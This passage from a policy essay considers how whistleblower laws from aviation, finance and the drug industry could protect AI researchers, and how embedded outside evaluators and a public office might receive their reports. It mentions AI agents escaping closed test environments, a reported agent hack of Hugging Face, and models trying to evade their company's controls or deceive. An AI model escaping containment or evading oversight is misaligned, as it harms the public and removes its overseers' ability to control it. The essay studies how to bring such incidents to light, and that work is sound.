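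The 30 cases support some of these recommendations much better than others. The recommendations to ban retaliation and build trust follow fairly directly from what happened to the whistleblowers and what had worried them. Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so Beri and Baker based their case for rewards mainly on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record. They also recommended allowing anonymous tips, even though few people in their sample had wanted anonymity. Their explanation is reasonable, but this recommendation rests more on their judgement than on their data.

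The sample also includes only people who reported. To learn what makes people speak up, one would compare them with colleagues who knew the same facts and stayed silent. Beri and Baker looked for such colleagues but found too little information to publish. They also acknowledge that 30 cases is a small sample and that famous cases may be unusual.

Beri and Baker's first two recommendations depend on each other because the size of the penalty limits the reward. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so even the SEC's top rate of 30% would give a whistleblower no more than $300,000. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage than the SEC does unless the penalties are very large, because people at leading AI companies may be giving up exceptional careers. They would keep the reward below the full penalty, since otherwise a company and an employee could agree to break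 the law, collect the reward and share the profit. They also advise governments to consider introducing rewards gradually, because AI companies might cite a very generous programme as a reason to resist audits.

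## Which of these protections would suit AI research staff?

Sayidali and colleagues argue that whistleblower laws work best when legislators design them to counter the ways a particular industry keeps insiders quiet. AI differs from aviation, finance and the drug industry in several ways that affect which of their protections are worth copying.

Many AI dangers are legal, so a law that covers only reports of lawbreaking would not protect researchers who report them. The harm may not have happened yet, so a researcher often has only a test result to show rather than physical evidence. Few officials have the training to judge that result, and disclosing its details may reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a researcher who loses her job has few places to find a similar one.

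| Feature | Found in | Would it suit AI staff? | Reason, or change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing-factor test | Aviation, finance | Yes, as it is | AI companies also hold most of the evidence |
| Ban on silencing contracts | Finance | With changes | Cover reports of danger and threats to block share sales |
| Cover for contractors and former staff | Drug fraud cases, New York law | With changes | Add outside evaluators |
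| Danger-based standard | Federal government | With changes | Protect early warnings as well as reports of serious danger |
| Non-punitive reporting | Aviation | With changes | The employer must waive its own penalties |
| Mandatory incident reports | Drug industry | With changes | Include near misses |
| Cash awards | Finance, drug industry | Not while fines are small | Raise fines or pay awards from another source |

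### Proving retaliation

The contributing-factor test helps workers in any industry whose employers hold the evidence. Suppose Tomek Korbak had reported a violation to a manager before OpenAI dismissed him, and could show that the report played some part in the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for the way he talked to METR. It would probably need to show how it had treated other employees who said too much to outsiders.

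But the test can't help a worker the rest of the law doesn't cover, such as someone who raised a concern only with an evaluator.

### Contracts that discourage reports

The SEC's rule against agreements that discourage reporting would suit AI research staff well, because an agreement can break the rule by its wording alone. OpenAI's exit agreements could silence former staff by threatening to cancel their equity units, even if the company never did so.

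A rule for AI would have to cover more than reports about securities. It should protect staff who tell any public authority about AI dangers, and forbid threats to cancel a person's shares or block their sale. OpenAI's 2023 contract allowed the company to do both.

The fines would also have to rise. Monolith paid the SEC $225,000, which is less than two months of share-based pay for one OpenAI employee at the company's 2025 average. A separate penalty for each person who signed would be harder for a company to ignore.

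### Evaluators, former staff and people on visas

More outsiders now work inside frontier AI companies. The evaluator Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI, checking whether models try to undermine the company's controls on them. They could come across an ignored warning as easily as an employee could, but OpenAI does not employ them. A law for AI should therefore cover anyone with authorised access to a company's unreleased models or internal records.

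Former staff need protection for longer than in most industries. The field has so few employers that one bad reference can do lasting damage, and a private company may control when its former employees can sell their shares.

For foreign staff, Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which the United States gives to some informants in criminal and terrorism cases. This would address a real fear, because foreign staff who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country. But Congress would probably have to widen the rules before someone could get an S visa for reporting a danger that broke no law.

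### Warnings that come early

Sayidali and colleagues conclude that if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the Hugging Face hack and warned a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee. A standard based on "substantial and specific danger" would make protection much more likely, since the employee could have described how the agents might get out and what they might reach.

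The standard works less well for earlier warnings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it disagreed with the company about the early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research, which it thought the models had plausibly crossed. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and much other confidential data.

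Suppose an Anthropic employee had reached METR's conclusion and reported it to an official. Her belief would have been reasonable, since expert reviewers with the same evidence shared it. But she might not have been able to claim a substantial danger, because she too thought the risk was low. A company sets an early-warning threshold so that it can act before the danger becomes serious, but a danger-based law might protect her only after it had become serious.

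Legislators could solve this by also protecting reports that a company has crossed one of its own warning thresholds or misjudged whether it has. California's SB 53 may already cover some of these reports, if the company's published framework required it to act when the threshold was crossed. But companies might respond by setting fewer or vaguer thresholds, so regulators would need some say in what the thresholds are.

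### Mistakes and near misses

The FAA can encourage pilots to report their mistakes by promising not to suspend their licences. AI researchers have no licence and are more likely to fear their employer, so the promise not to punish them would have to come from the company. The joint programmes at airlines, in which the company, the union and the FAA review reports together, are a closer model than NASA's system. At an AI company without a union, an outside evaluator could take the union's place.

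A company that followed the aviation model would not punish an employee for a single inadvertent breach that they reported promptly. Jasmine Wang says she committed such a breach when she opened an executive's email. OpenAI alleges repeated breaches, so this rule might not have saved her job. But under the model, the company would have had to decide whether her breach was inadvertent and explain its decision to people outside management.

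Non-punitive reporting would do little for the hypothetical researcher, because it forgives mistakes and she hasn't made one. A mandatory incident report would help her more. If AI companies had to report every escape from a closed test environment, as drug companies must report serious and unexpected harms, her report would be routine paperwork. A regulator would have her result even if the executive still launched the model.

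OpenAI's record suggests that companies don't reliably volunteer this information. It disclosed the Hugging Face hack only after Hugging Face announced the breach, according to Koch and his co-authors. The public later learned of incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and websites of US government agencies. Altman said of the delays that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked".

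SB 53 already makes frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state, but most kinds of incident on its list involve actual harm. A rule that also covered near misses would need careful wording, because safety teams deliberately provoke bad behaviour and a company may record hundreds of escapes in such tests. The rule could require a report only when an agent gets past a barrier that the company was relying on. That would include the researcher's finding, because her company was relying on its closed environment to contain the agent.

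### When only a few people could have written the report

NASA protects pilots by removing their names, and this works because so many pilots fly the same routes. An AI company may need only a few minutes to list everyone who could have seen a test result. A simple formula shows how much the size of the group matters:

*chance that she wrote the report = w ÷ (w + n − 1)*

Here *n* is the number of people who could have written the report, and *w* is how many times more likely the company thinks she is to have written it than any one of the others. If she has complained before, *w* might be 10. The figures below are illustrative.

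| Who could have written it? | Has she complained before? | Chance that she wrote it, as the company sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pilots who flew the same route | Yes | 1% |
| Eight people who saw the test result | No | 13% |
| Eight people who saw the test result | Yes | 59% |
| Three people who attended a meeting that the report describes | Yes | 83% |

An employer can retaliate on suspicion alone. In the third row, there is a 41% chance that somebody else wrote the report, so the employer might well punish an innocent person. The law should therefore protect anyone an employer mistakes for a whistleblower.

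Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips, but the median organisation in their sample had about 38,000 employees, whereas OpenAI had roughly 4,000 in 2025. Anonymity couldn't be a researcher's main protection from her employer, because a smaller company might more easily guess who sent the tip. Anonymous tips would still be worth accepting, since they would keep her name out of the press and let her ask for advice before committing herself.

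If companies let more staff see safety results, it would be harder to work out which of them had raised a concern. But companies limit who sees sensitive work to guard against spies, and tighter security makes a whistleblower easier to identify.

Regulators could get around the problem by concealing that they had received a tip, rather than who sent it. If an official received a warning about escapes at one company, she could ask every frontier AI company for its records of the relevant tests, and none of them could be sure that anyone had reported it. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so this would be more practical than in an industry with thousands of employers. Regular inspections would provide the same cover, as long as inspectors did not go straight to the document the whistleblower had mentioned.

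### What a reward would be worth

If California added rewards to SB 53 at the SEC's rates, the law's $1 million cap on penalties would limit those rewards to between $100,000 and $300,000. Even the largest would replace only a tenth of the hypothetical researcher's $3 million in unvested shares, and less than 6% of the $5.4 million she could lose in the worst case.

It may seem unfair to compare the award with her full loss, since she might keep her job. Her expected loss was $110,000 in the best case and $540,000 in the worst. But the award is uncertain too. About 15% of the people whose claims the SEC ruled on in its 2025 fiscal year received one. At that rate, the chance of a $300,000 award is worth about $45,000:

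*0.15 × $300,000 = $45,000*

That is less than half of her expected loss in the best case, where she would need a 37% chance of the largest award to break even. In the worst case, even a guaranteed award would not cover her loss. The 15% figure is rough. A well-placed insider would have better odds than the average applicant, but the figure leaves out everyone whose tip never led to a penalty.

Larger fines could produce an award that covers most or all of the researcher's possible loss. Under the daily fines proposed in the draft Great American AI Act, a company that hid an incident for 30 days could owe $30 million, and an award at the SEC's rates would be between $3 million and $9 million.

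But rewards paid out of fines, however large the fines, would not cover a warning that stops a company from breaking a rule, because there would be no fine. A government could pay for such warnings from a public fund, as software companies pay people who find security flaws before anyone exploits them. Officials would then have to decide how much preventing an accident was worth.

An AI award programme would also need a policy on whistleblowers who helped cause the problem. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had taken part in the wrongdoing. An engineer who reports a dangerous model may have helped build it, and she may know more about the danger than anyone else. The SEC can cut awards to whistleblowers who took part in the wrongdoing, but doing the same in AI might discourage the most useful reports.

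A law that restored lost shares would probably matter more to most AI researchers than a whistleblower award. The amount restored would not depend on the size of a fine, and the law would also help someone whose warning had prevented the harm.

### Who should receive a report?

A good recipient would understand the report, have the power to act on it and keep its contents safe. No existing body clearly meets all three conditions.

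Government agencies can demand documents. California's attorney general can already investigate a breach of SB 53, and the SEC has years of experience handling tips. But their staff may need months to work out whether an agent's escape from a test environment is alarming or routine, and the launch in the hypothetical case is three weeks away.

The AI whistleblower office that Beri and Baker propose could hire technical staff and learn how each company works. It should receive far fewer tips than the SEC because it would have only a few companies to watch, though it would still need people to sift them. Trust would take longer to build, and Beri and Baker note that earlier whistleblower programmes started slowly, possibly because people had not heard of them.

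Such an office would be more useful if the government could also stop a launch. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a regulator approve the largest AI models before training and again before release, much as the FAA certifies aircraft designs. It warns that companies might evade the rules by using unapproved models internally, and recommends stronger whistleblower protections. The researcher's report could then delay the launch, because the regulator could withhold approval. But the scheme would slow the industry and require the regulator to judge every large model, even those nobody had complained about.

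Outside evaluators can understand a technical warning fastest, and some of them already work inside the companies. But they can't order a company to do anything, and American law generally doesn't protect an employee who confides in them.

### What evaluators could see and publish in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and said their role would include reporting incidents. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators would instead see that information and tell the public what they concluded.

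Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of its own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides whether information belongs to one of them.

METR used this access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence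 METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Redactions had mattered less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may arise because a company can often let an evaluator describe an agent's bad behaviour without revealing how it built the agent, whereas its rivals want to know how fast its research is moving. If so, a whistleblower's warning is most likely to be redacted from an evaluator's public report when the danger comes from a secret technique,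 as critics feared with GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI chose four evaluators and gave each a narrower task. They can examine unreleased models, source code, training data and internal monitoring records as their work requires, according to 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anyone who handles sensitive material must work in OpenAI's offices on its devices. The board's Safety and Security Committee can read the evaluators' reports without the redactions OpenAI may make for the public.

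Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Altman had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and pointed out that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but he agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise.

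The hypothetical researcher might be able to use these arrangements if she worked at OpenAI. Her finding might interest Apollo Research, whose staff are looking for signs that models evade control. If they confirmed it, their full report would go to directors who might be able to delay the launch, even if OpenAI redacted the details from the public version. But a team with a fixed task can't pursue every concern, and a four-month project may not produce a report within three weeks.

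She would also have to consider whether it was safe to talk to them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for discussions with employees and for resolving disputes. After the October dismissals, staff will want a plain promise that they can't be fired for answering an evaluator honestly. Anonymity wouldn't help much here either, because if an evaluator interviews only 15 people, as METR did at Anthropic, the company may be able to guess who supplied a particular detail.

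### How independent are the evaluators?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared this with the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

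METR's reports in November weaken the charge that it is too friendly. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold and told readers how much evidence the company had redacted. The objection about access is harder to answer, because Anthropic gave METR access by choice. Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise, but a bank can't send its examiners away because it dislikes their findings.

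A government could fix this by guaranteeing evaluators' access and paying for their work. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Until a law guarantees access, evaluators are better placed to advise a public office than to replace one. The office could receive a report, ask an evaluator whether the danger was real, and use its own powers to act on the answer.

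### Leaks and espionage

Companies argue that each additional person who receives their secrets is someone else a spy can recruit or a hacker can attack. Theft is a serious concern in AI because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has the model itself. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused through outside parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020.

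Attackers also target AI evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used up a large amount of credit on public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake, but they failed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

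Security measures from other industries can reduce the risk. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies vet outside reviewers much as they vet new employees, give each one access only to what the job requires, and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised reading room. *Certified Safe* recommends that a regulator take similar care with information and personnel. Congress could also require the people who receive AI reports to hold security clearances. That would shrink the pool of experts an office could hire, and many AI researchers are foreign citizens who would struggle to qualify.

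Limiting what whistleblowers may disclose, and to whom, would also help. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) studied how countries could check, without exposing secrets, that others were following shared AI rules. They include whistleblower programmes among their six main methods, but only for narrow reports that are not made public. They consider these programmes relatively simple to set up but are unsure how well the programmes would work, because a violation that needs only a few loyal people may never produce a whistleblower.

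Some security measures would make whistleblowing more dangerous. Homewood and colleagues recommend an audit trail that records which files a reviewer has opened. If the company keeps that record, it can see that an evaluator opened an obscure test result the day after talking to a particular researcher. The same risk may arise when evaluators work on the company's own devices. An independent office could keep the records instead and let the company see them only if there was evidence of a leak.

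A first report need not contain any secrets. The hypothetical researcher could tell a public office that her company had run an escape test on a certain date, that the result had alarmed her and that a memo about it existed. A spy who intercepted her message would learn little about how the model worked. Officials could then demand the memo and read it in a secure room. An evaluator who received the same tip would need the company's consent to see the memo.
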